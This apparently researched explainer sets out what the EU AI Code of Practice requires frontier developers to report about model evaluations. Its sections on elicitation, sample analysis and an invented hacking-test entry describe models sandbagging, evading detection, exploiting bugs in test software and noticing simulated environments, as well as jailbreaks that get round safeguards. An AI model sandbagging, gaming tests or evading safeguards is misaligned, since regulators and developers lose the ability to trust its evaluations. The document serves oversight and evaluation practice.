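# What the EU code of practice requires AI companies to report about model evaluations

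## The AI Act, the code of practice and the Model Report

In a Safety and Security Model Report, the developer of one of the most advanced AI models tells the AI Office how it tested the model for large-scale dangers, what the tests found, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Companies must submit these reports if they have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the code come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and apply to every company that offers a model this advanced in the EU, whether or not it has signed.

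### Which models carry systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can handle many kinds of task, and other companies can build products on it. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the consolidated wording of July 2026, sets out basic duties for all providers. They must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

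Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. In the Act, systemic risk means a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, one that could spread widely and do serious damage to the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, gives the current text. The provider of such a model must:

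- evaluate it with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The legal test for this group is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, put the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at 10^23 operations, a hundred times lower,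 and named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above the higher threshold.

The threshold can misclassify models in both directions, and the Act provides for both. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold this classification, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A developer that reached frontier performance with unusually little computing power could therefore still have the same duties, even though its model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission may change the threshold as technology develops, but it is still 10^25 in the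 text of July 2026.

### What a code of practice is for

As CSET pointed out, Article 55 obliges providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but leaves unclear what this involves in practice. The article does not use the term "Model Report". The Act leaves such detail to codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes that translate Articles 53 and 55 into specific commitments, and it may invite providers, national authorities, academics and civil society groups to take part.

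The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, which came out about ten weeks late. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models. The third, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk. Its authors include three working-group chairs (Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament) and six vice-chairs (Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Anka Reuel, Alexander Zacherl, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung). The chapter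 has appendices for technical matters and ten Commitments, divided into numbered Measures, with the reporting duty in Commitment 7.

The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. Its guidelines add that signatories will enjoy "increased trust from the Commission", as quoted by the law firm Skadden (2025). Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means".

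Samwald and colleagues state among the code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. In a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (official text on EUR-Lex), the EU's legislators wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators assume an adherent company to be compliant. Some early commentary, such as CSET's in July 2025, went too far in saying that signatories would gain this presumption. Only a harmonised European standard can grant it, and the Act lets providers rely on a code until such a standard appears. A signatory that files a complete Model Report has thus followed an accepted route to compliance, but the AI Office can still find that it broke the law.

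The Omnibus also changed how a code gets official standing. Originally the Commission could give a code general validity across the EU by approving it in an implementing act. Now it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. This code had already been assessed, and *EU AI Act*, by Latham & Watkins, records that the Commission and the Board both endorsed it on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began.

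### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025, and any model that reached the EU market from that day on had to comply at once. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could demand information, require access to models or order recalls only from 2 August 2026. Fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, became possible on the same day. During the year in between, the Commission expected providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

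Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. All four of CSET's examples belong to this older group.

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed none of these dates. Its new wording of Articles 111 and 113, which govern timing, leaves the rules for general-purpose models unchanged. It did postpone most of the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to December 2027 or August 2028.

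### The process behind every report

A Model Report documents the outcome of a four-step process, which Samwald and colleagues set out in Measure 1.2. The report makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know that process.

1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists the systemic risks its model might create. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It then looks at what could give rise to each risk, including what the model can do, what it tends to do, and the setting in which people will use it. For every risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.
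2. **Analyse them.** The company gathers outside information, such as research literature and records of past incidents, and runs model evaluations. These are tests of what the model can do, tends to do or brings about, and they range from question sets to trials of how much the model helps human participants. The company uses the results to model how each scenario would unfold and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate". Monitoring after release feeds into the analysis too.
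3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The company compares each risk, and the overall risk, with criteria it has set down beforehand, and leaves a margin for error.
4. **Mitigate and repeat.** If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and goes back to the first step. Until it finds the risks acceptable it may not proceed, and it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

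Suppose a company worries about its new model's hacking skills. It writes a scenario in which a criminal group uses the model to break into hospital networks, then tests the model on realistic intrusion tasks. The model does better than the company's criteria allow, so the company installs filters that block such requests and limits the strongest version to vetted customers. It must then reassess the risk with those safeguards in place, including whether attackers could get around them. The Model Report must cover all of this.

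Companies must complete the full process at least once before putting the model on the market, and again whenever something undermines the original conclusion. They do not have to redo parts of earlier assessments that still apply. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at "trigger points" they choose, such as after a certain amount of training computation. These tests do not have to meet the code's full quality standards for evaluations.

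Companies have some latitude over which risks they identify, but four are compulsory. The authors call them "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks**: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain them.
- **Loss of control**: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception by the model, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals.
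- **Cyber offence**: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**: the model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

For these four, a company must also use measurable tiers of model capability to judge whether the risk is acceptable. For other risks, it may use different criteria where tiers do not suit. When companies list other possible systemic risks, they must draw on examples given by Samwald and colleagues, including threats to public mental health, discrimination, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The company itself first judges whether any of these is a systemic risk of a particular model, and the Model Report must describe how the company reached that judgement.

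### Four documents that are easy to confuse

The chapter creates several kinds of paperwork, and commentators sometimes run them together.

| Document | What it covers | When the AI Office sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (Commitment 1) | The company's general method: its risk criteria, planned safeguards, lines of responsibility and forecasts of when its models will reach higher risk tiers | Within five business days after the company confirms it, and after each update |
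| Model Report (Commitment 7) | The application of that method to one model, with results and reasons | By the time the model goes on the EU market, and after updates |
| Serious incident report (Commitment 9) | One harmful event in which a model was involved | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Additional records (Measure 10.1) | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures | Only on request |

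A company sets its criteria in the Framework and applies them in the Model Report. It must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. CSET noted that fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder for a company to adjust its tolerance for risk when a launch is near.

Incident reports have their own deadlines. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model itself), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

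The records under Measure 10.1 matter most for anyone interested in evaluations, because they contain details the Model Report can leave out. The Model Report needs only a "high-level description" of the model's architecture, while the records must describe it in detail. The records must also give detailed descriptions of how the model fits into larger AI systems, which evaluations the company ran, including their results and strategies, and which safety mitigations it applied. The company must keep all this for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also track its key risk decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods, but it doesn't have to compile that material until the AI Office asks for it. The AI Office may therefore be able to get more detail than a Model Report provides, if it knows what to ask for.

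Companies send frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports to the regulator through an online channel called EU SEND. The European Commission also lists a filing there for providers that have not signed the code to report how they intend to comply with the Act. Outsiders can read in the code what a Model Report must contain, but they mostly cannot check what a given company submitted because the confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover it.

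### What goes into a Model Report

The report begins with a description of the model, as set out in Measure 7.1. The company describes in general terms how it built the model, what the model can do and tends to do, and how it differs from the company's earlier models. It also describes past and expected uses, including any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It lists the versions on the market or in use and explains how their risks and safeguards differ. Readers need this list to interpret the test results, because a version with filters can behave very differently from one without them under the same test. Finally, the company describes how it intends the model to behave. This covers the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions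 the model receives before a user types anything.

Measure 7.5 has a wider purpose, requiring the company to give the AI Office whatever it needs to see whether the model changes the risk landscape in ways that affect how companies assess and limit risk. Samwald and colleagues give four examples: new scaling laws (regular relationships between, say, computing power and performance) that point to new ways of improving models, much more efficient architectures, techniques that make it easier to train across many sites, and signs that humans can no longer follow a model's written reasoning as well as before. Some of these would be among a company's most valuable secrets. They would also give the regulator early warning that a threshold based on computing power, or a safeguard based on reading a model's reasoning, was becoming less useful. Even a company that is allowed to deliver its full report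 late must send this part without delay, together with its reasons for proceeding.

The seven Measures of Commitment 7 divide the work as follows:

- **7.1, model description and behaviour:** what the model is, its uses and versions, and how the company intends it to behave.
- **7.2, reasons for proceeding:** why the risks are acceptable, what would overturn that conclusion, and how the company took its decision.
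- **7.3, documentation:** the risk analysis, including evaluation methods, results and sample outputs, along with safeguards and plans for the next six months.
- **7.4, external reports:** available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having involved no outside evaluator.
- **7.5, changes to the risk landscape:** technical developments with consequences beyond the one model.
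- **7.6, updates:** the events that oblige a company to revise its report, and a six-monthly update for its most capable models.
- **7.7, notification:** when the AI Office gets access, without redactions except where national security law requires them.

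## What must be reported about evaluation methods and results

Three points of Measure 7.3(1) contain most of what a Model Report must cover about evaluations. Under point (d), a signatory describes the risks and compares the risks when its safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully brought out. Under point (e), it gives its test results and explains its methods, and under point (f), it attaches samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The code introduces these items with the word "including", which, according to its glossary, marks "the minimum required". A signatory can therefore cover every item and still not meet the requirement if it omits something else the AI Office needs to understand the results.

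### Results and methods

A signatory must report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It is unclear whether "relevant" modifies "results" or "model evaluations". If it modifies "results", a company could report the overall score of a hacking test and omit the breakdown by difficulty as irrelevant. Under the other reading, the company must report every result of a relevant test, including unfavourable ones. The wording of point (f), "each relevant model evaluation", favours this stricter reading.

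Five descriptions must accompany the results:

- **How the company conducted the evaluations.** Samwald and colleagues list no particulars here. The obvious ones are the model version, the number of attempts at each task, and the limits on time, computing power and tools.
- **The tests and tasks.** The name of a test is rarely enough. A "simulated network" can be a toy with one well-known hole, or a close copy of a hospital's systems with active defences.
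- **The scoring.** The reader needs to know who or what judged the outputs and what counted as success. If a task counts as solved when one attempt in ten succeeds, the score can be several times the success rate of a single attempt.
- **The elicitation.** This is the work the company did to bring out the model's full abilities.
- **The comparisons.** The company must describe how the scores compare with human baselines (the results of people doing the same tasks), across the model versions, and across the evaluation settings.

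The qualifier "where applicable" is in brackets directly after "human baselines", so a company may have grounds to leave out a human comparison, but the wording has no such exception for versions and settings. In their glossary, Samwald and colleagues explain that "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions.

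Companies can find more detail in guidance from a network of government institutes whose members include the EU. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by Britain's AI Security Institute, the guidance covers the settings under which a model produces its answers, scoring criteria, elicitation and logs. The network wrote it for outside evaluators, and it does not bind signatories. Still, a company that left out of its descriptions something the network treats as good practice could expect to be asked why, since the EU is a member.

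### The elicitation standard

A model may be able to do much more than it did under the conditions of a particular test. Appendix 3.2 therefore sets a standard for elicitation, and point (e) requires the company to describe how it elicited the model's capabilities. The techniques must be "at least state-of-the-art", which in the glossary means the forefront of the field, beyond what companies already accept as best practice.

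Companies must limit the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Under-elicitation means that testers get less out of the model than its users later will, perhaps because the prompts were poor or testing stopped too early. The deception of concern is in particular "sandbagging", where the model deliberately does worse than it can. Samwald and colleagues suggest that testers allow the model more computing power per answer, change its rate limits, give it tools, or fine-tune it (train it further for the task). They also suggest improving the prompts and the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and act over many steps.

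At a minimum, the company must match two things:

- **The skill of the relevant misusers.** If the risk scenario involves a criminal gang with good programmers, the testers must be able to get as much out of the model as that gang could.
- **The expected use.** The test must give the model equivalent tools and scaffolding to those in the products the company plans or is considering. It must also reflect how customers already use similar models, if the company knows of such uses and cannot exclude them for its own model.

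The company writes the risk scenarios itself, so it can make the first of these minimums easier to meet by assuming unskilled attackers. The separate duty to use state-of-the-art techniques limits this problem because it applies whoever the attackers are. But the AI Office can only judge whether the company has met the first minimum if the report describes the assumed attackers as well as the techniques.

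Even good elicitation goes out of date as scaffolding and techniques improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the Framework the company adopted under the code, therefore treats one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". Sandbagging is harder to allow for. OpenAI's lowest loss-of-control tier covers models that may subtly underperform in tests when someone instructs them to, and its middle tier covers models that can reliably evade detection across many evaluation methods. A low score from a middle-tier model would be weak evidence of safety, and a careful report would have to explain why the company trusted the score.

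Since Model Reports are largely confidential, what companies publish about elicitation is the nearest available evidence of their practice. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), compared the publications of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. For five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) it found no mention of elicitation measures at all. The other three gave real detail:

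- Anthropic reported token limits (caps on the amount of text the model processes) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompts that testers revised after studying failures, and tests of "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests.
- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per task in Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber tests.
- OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges for GPT-5. It also stated that it used custom training, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but did not specify in which evaluations.

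A general statement like the one in the GPT-5 example could easily reappear in a Model Report. The AI Office would learn from it which techniques the company has, but not whether a particular low score came from a test that used them.

### Risk with safeguards and with the model fully elicited

Under point (d), the company must describe each systemic risk, justify the description, give its estimate of the risk's probability and severity, and compare the risk "with safety and security mitigations implemented" to the risk "with the model fully elicited".

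The comparison shows how much a model's risk depends on its safeguards. Two models may pose the same low risk as released, one because it is bad at hacking and the other because filters block its hacking. The second becomes dangerous as soon as someone gets past the filters or steals the model. Samwald and colleagues do not say explicitly that "fully elicited" means without safeguards, but it is hard to see what else it could mean in practice, since evaluators cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses hacking tasks. They also say that evaluation teams should have access to a helpful-only version of the model, where appropriate.

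The company must also test its safeguards. Under Appendix 3.3, the more it relies on a particular safeguard to call the risk acceptable, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard. A company that relies on one filter must therefore test it thoroughly, including against attacks such as jailbreaking (using prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) or fine-tuning the restrictions away. It must consider whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented, disabled or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. These tests are model evaluations too, so their relevant results belong in the report under point (e).

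Harmful manipulation may be the hardest of the four compulsory risks to report in this form. Point (d) calls for an estimate, but OpenAI writes that it currently estimates probability and severity for the other three and is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. It considers monitoring after release a better way to address many of these risks than testing before release. A rough label such as "moderate" would be an acceptable form of estimate under the code, but the company would still have to justify it and make the comparison, and it would have little test evidence for either.

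### What five random samples can show

Point (f) requires companies to show the AI Office examples of the model behaviour that scores summarise. For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. A sample may be a single answer or a whole "trajectory", the step-by-step record of what a model did during a long task. The company must also supply any trajectories that "materially inform" the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more, the company must provide "a sufficiently large number" of random samples from the evaluation in question.

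Five samples are useful for spotting common problems. If a broken tool spoils 60% of the runs in a hacking test, making the model look weaker than it is, there is a 99% chance that at least one of five random samples will show the fault. Readers can also use the samples to see what the tasks look like and whether the scoring makes sense.

A few random samples are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it occurs in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing it in five samples is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%.

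| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that five samples include it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 149 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 25% | 76% | 11 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

Five samples without a behaviour are weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a behaviour that occurs in 45% of runs would still be absent from all five about one time in 20. Many of the behaviours that matter most for loss of control, such as a model hiding its abilities or tampering with its test, could be dangerous at far lower rates.

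Samples are more likely to reveal a behaviour that turns up in many different tests. A report on 30 relevant evaluations contains at least 150 samples, enough for a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that appears in 2% of runs in every evaluation. Samples from other tests don't help reveal a behaviour that only one kind of test provokes.

The code also does not specify who draws the samples or how. Five runs from a test with 40 tasks cover at most five of the tasks, and if the company tested several versions of the model, the draw may miss the most dangerous one. A company that drew several sets and submitted the mildest would break the rule, because its samples would no longer be random, but the AI Office could not tell from the samples alone. The code does not expressly require companies to record how they drew the samples, although a record such as a script that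 anyone can rerun would let the AI Office check the draw with little effort.

To learn about rare behaviour, the AI Office therefore relies much on the company's duty to hand over revealing trajectories, because the company has seen all the runs, or could have, and the AI Office has not. Its right to ask for more samples is a real check, but it must first have some reason to ask. What counts as a "sufficiently large number" must also depend on how rare the behaviour is. It takes about 150 samples to be likely to catch a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, and about 300 for one that occurs in 1%.

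The AI Office has other ways to get information. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also run its own evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act, as Martino Lena (2026) noted in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, and then it would not have to rely on the company's samples at all.

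Samples from some tests will contain dangerous material, such as working attack code. The AISI article mentions advice from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators withhold sensitive details, including cyber datasets and jailbreak methods, when they share their work. Signatories cannot withhold such details from the AI Office because redactions are tightly limited, so a secure channel and the confidentiality rules have to protect them.

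### An invented report entry, complete and thin

The following entry returns to the company that worries about attacks on hospitals, and is invented except that its risk tiers resemble OpenAI's. A model in OpenAI's second cyber tier gives small organisations substantial help, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model in the third tier can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

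A complete entry might read like this:

- **Conduct, point (e)(i).** Staff ran the evaluation from 5 to 23 October 2026 on an isolated network. In each configuration, the model had ten attempts at every task, with a limit of eight hours and five million tokens per attempt.
- **Tests and tasks, (e)(ii).** There are 40 tasks. In each, the model starts with an ordinary employee's login on a simulated hospital network and must copy a marked file from a protected server. Twenty-five tasks involve publicly known software flaws. The other 15 involve flaws that staff created for this test and have not published.
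- **Scoring, (e)(iii).** A script checks whether the model copied the file. A task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Two specialists read every successful attempt and 100 failed ones, and struck out three successes in which the model had exploited a bug in the test software.
- **Elicitation, (e)(iv).** The scenario assumes a criminal group of five skilled people with free agent software and €20,000 for computing. Staff matched that software and budget and added the tools of the company's planned coding agent. They also fine-tuned the helpful-only version on 2,000 solved exercises and revised the prompts four times. To check for sandbagging, they removed signs that the network was a simulation, which raised the number of solved tasks from 21 to 22.
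- **Results and comparisons, (e)(v).** With full elicitation, the helpful-only version solved 22 tasks: 17 with known flaws and 5 with unpublished ones. With only a basic terminal it solved 12. The release version, with safeguards and full tools, solved 2. The previous model's helpful-only version solved 13. Professional security testers, three per task with eight hours each, solved 26. With three attempts per task instead of ten, the new model solved 18.
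- **Safeguard tests, Appendix 3.3.** Six specialists spent ten days attacking the release version's safeguards. Their best jailbreak raised its score from 2 tasks to 7. Staff then changed the filter, and the same jailbreak produced 3.
- **Risk, (d).** Fully elicited and without safeguards, the model reaches Tier 2, and a successful attack by such a group within a year is likely. With safeguards it is unlikely. The severity is high in both cases. The estimate assumes that nobody steals the model and that staff can block new jailbreaks within days.
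- **Samples, (f).** The annex contains full logs of five attempts from each of the four configurations, with the script that drew them at random. It also contains one log that staff selected, in which the model remarked that the network looked artificial and stopped before the last step.

The company could have described the same work in four sentences:

> The model attempted a suite of realistic cybersecurity tasks with state-of-the-art elicitation. It solved 5% of them, well below human experts. Safeguards performed well, and the cyber risk is moderate. The annex contains five sample outputs.

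Nothing in the thin version is plainly false. Two tasks out of 40 is 5%, and the professionals solved 65%. But a reader would never guess that the same model, without its safeguards, solved more than half the tasks. Measured against the wording of the code, the entry fails in at least eight places:

| Words of the code | What the thin entry lacks |
|---|---|
| "all results" | Every score except the lowest |
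| "how the evaluations were conducted" | The number of attempts, the limits and the version |
| "the tests and tasks involved" | Any account of what the model had to do |
| "how the model evaluations were scored" | The definition of a solved task |
| "how the model was elicited" | The techniques: the entry only repeats the standard they should meet |
| "across the model versions, and across the evaluation settings" | Both comparisons |
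| "a comparison between systemic risks" | A second estimate, for the model fully elicited |
| "random samples" | Any sign that the company drew the five outputs at random |

The company would also breach the rule on trajectories that "materially inform" the understanding of a risk by leaving out the log in which the model stopped early. The AI Office could not discover that breach by reading the entry. The human comparison is less clearly a breach. "Well below human experts" compares the scores, but it hardly describes how they compare, because it omits the experts' result and the conditions under which they worked.

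### Relevant, where applicable, description: the hard cases

The thin entry is an easy case. Harder cases depend on the meaning of "relevant", "where applicable" and "description", which Samwald and colleagues do not define in their glossary. The AI Office may issue guidance on the code's concepts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Until it does so for these terms, companies have to interpret them using ordinary legal methods.

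The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies those methods to Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose, with attention to proportionality. The same approach applies to Commitment 7. In their recitals, Samwald and colleagues call for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and for detail in proportion to the risk.

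The surrounding text helps most in interpreting the word "description" in point (e). Elsewhere, the code requires a "high-level description" of some matters and a "detailed description" of others, such as the evaluations in the records under Measure 10.1. A plain "description" presumably falls between the two, so a company need not reproduce its laboratory notes, but a general summary is not enough.

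If a company describes its prompts and tools but doesn't mention fine-tuning, the reader may still wonder whether it did any. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is stricter. Where it requires developers to "state whether" they met a condition, they must answer yes or no, or give details that make the answer clear. For some criteria, though, it allows a general statement about a whole group of tests. A signatory could sensibly adopt the yes-or-no rule for elicitation, where an omission can make a weak test look strong.

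"Where applicable" is easy to apply in some cases. A human baseline makes sense for a hacking task, which professionals can attempt, but much less sense for a test of whether a model resists being shut down. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a task that people could do but that nobody has yet tried on people. Point (e) is about describing comparisons, and reading it as a duty to carry out new human studies would be a stretch. However, if good evaluators in the field routinely collect human baselines, the duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations may require one anyway.

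"Relevant" is the most elastic of the three terms, and the most tempting to stretch.

A company might plan an evaluation with 40 hacking tasks and abandon it after 12. If the test software crashed and produced no usable output, there is nothing relevant to report. If the model solved 10 of the 12, the partial result is clearly relevant to the risk, whatever the reason for stopping. Any other reading would let companies avoid reporting bad results by stopping tests early. A reasonable criterion for reporting is whether the result would change the risk estimate or the company's confidence in it.

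Martino Lena argued that providers do not have to disclose their decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. This is a fair criticism of point (e), which covers methods and results but does not mention the decision to stop. The claim is too broad for signatories, however, because the AI Office can request their records of key decisions, although it would first have to suspect that a test had been abandoned.

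Point (e) has no exception for the lighter tests that companies run during development. Some companies will rely on a test of an early version of the model that still applies, instead of running a new one. In that case the result is certainly relevant, and the report should make clear which version was tested.

A result from an early version of the model can also be relevant when the company does not rely on it. Suppose the early version solved 15 tasks and the final version solved 9 before any safeguards were added. Later training may have weakened the skill or taught the model to hide it, and the AI Office would want to know which. If the early version solved nothing and a full test of the final version has replaced that result, the company can reasonably leave the early result out of the report and keep it in its records.

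The duty to report "all results" covers a relevant result from a discarded model version, even if the company does not have to compare that version with the final model. A company might argue that no such comparison is required because "the model versions" in point (e) means the versions it lists under Measure 7.1, which are those on the market or in use. The glossary offers some support for this reading, since an early version is usually neither the most advanced nor widely used, but the glossary's list is open-ended.

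A company might consider a result flawed because, for example, the test questions had leaked into the training data or the scoring script accepted wrong answers. Appendix 3.1 requires rigorous evaluations, so the company might argue that a flawed test is not a proper evaluation and that its result is therefore irrelevant. But the company would be the only judge of the flaw, and it has a motive to look for errors in alarming results and not in reassuring ones.

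The safer reading is that the company should report the original score, the suspected flaw and the result of any repeat. If the flaw is real, this only adds a paragraph to the report. OpenAI's stated practice supports this reading. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A company that cautious in its decisions has little reason to omit a doubtful result from its report. The case for omitting a result is strongest when the flaw is easy to verify, such as a script that marked every answer correct, because the score then contains no information about the model.

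## Whether the required detail lets a reader check and compare results

The code sets a demanding standard for how companies must test their models, but it has few rules on how much evidence they must report to show that they met it. A company can therefore report every relevant result and still leave the AI Office unable to tell whether the results are sound, or whether its model is more dangerous than a competitor's.

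### The standard for a rigorous evaluation

Appendix 3.1 requires signatories to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour". Samwald and colleagues divide this into three qualities, which they define in the glossary:

- **Internal validity** means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting, with no flaws of method that could undermine them. If a model fails a hacking task because its tools crashed, the result lacks internal validity. The glossary lists eleven ways of showing this quality. They include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power (the chance that a test detects a real difference), keeping test data out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions, reading the model's trajectories in detail, and checking whether human graders agree with each other.
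- **External validity** means that the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A model that breaks into a simulated network with no active defenders might fail against a real hospital. The company can document the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is.
- **Reproducibility** means that the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check them. Suggested evidence includes peer review, a successful repeat by an independent party, and the secure release of evaluation data and code to the AI Office. Companies can also use publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools.

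A test can do well on one quality and badly on another. A multiple-choice virology exam is easy to repeat and score accurately, but it is weak evidence about whether a novice could produce a virus. A laboratory study with human participants tests this much more directly, but few outsiders could afford to repeat it.

All of the suggested methods are optional, because the glossary introduces each list with "e.g." It also gives no minimum sample size. A company could show internal validity without calculating statistical significance if its other evidence was good enough.

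### What the report can leave out

Appendix 3.1 governs how companies test, while Measure 7.3 governs what they report. Measure 7.3 requires results, descriptions of methods and random samples, but it doesn't mention validity or reproducibility. Within Commitment 7, "external validity" appears only in Measure 7.6, which gives developments that materially undermine it as an example of grounds for updating a report. A company may therefore have to update its report because a test has lost its external validity, even though the list of contents didn't expressly require the company to demonstrate that validity.

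The code also has no template for the report, no common metric and no statistical minimum. The drafters deliberately omitted a metric. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no key performance indicators, and the drafters told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version.

In the invented hacking test from the previous section, the new model solved 22 of 40 tasks, or 55%, with full elicitation. If those tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 40% to 69%. A reader who is given only the 55% figure can't tell how wide this range is.

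The previous model solved 13 of the same tasks. How strongly this suggests progress depends on which tasks each model solved. Suppose the new model solved all 13 of the old model's tasks and nine more. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose the new model solved 22 tasks that the old one didn't, and the old model solved 13 that the new one didn't. Equally good models would then produce a split this uneven about 18% of the time. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the totals alone, and the code does not expressly require companies to report results for each task.

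Comparing companies is harder still. A company can make all the comparisons that Measure 7.3 requires using only its own tests. It does not have to use the same tests as its competitors or score them in the same way, and scoring choices can make a large difference:

- **Repeated attempts.** A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt will score about 10% if it gets one attempt. If it gets ten independent attempts and one success is enough, it will score about 65% on average.
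- **Refusals.** As Martino Lena noted, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, because a model that declines a task may still be capable of it. Suppose a model solves 22 of 40 tasks, refuses ten and fails eight. It scores 80% under OpenAI's rule and 55% if refusals count as failures.

Either rule for scoring refusals is defensible. A signatory must describe its scoring, so the AI Office should at least learn which rule the company used. But the Office can convert one score into the other only if the report also gives the number of refusals.

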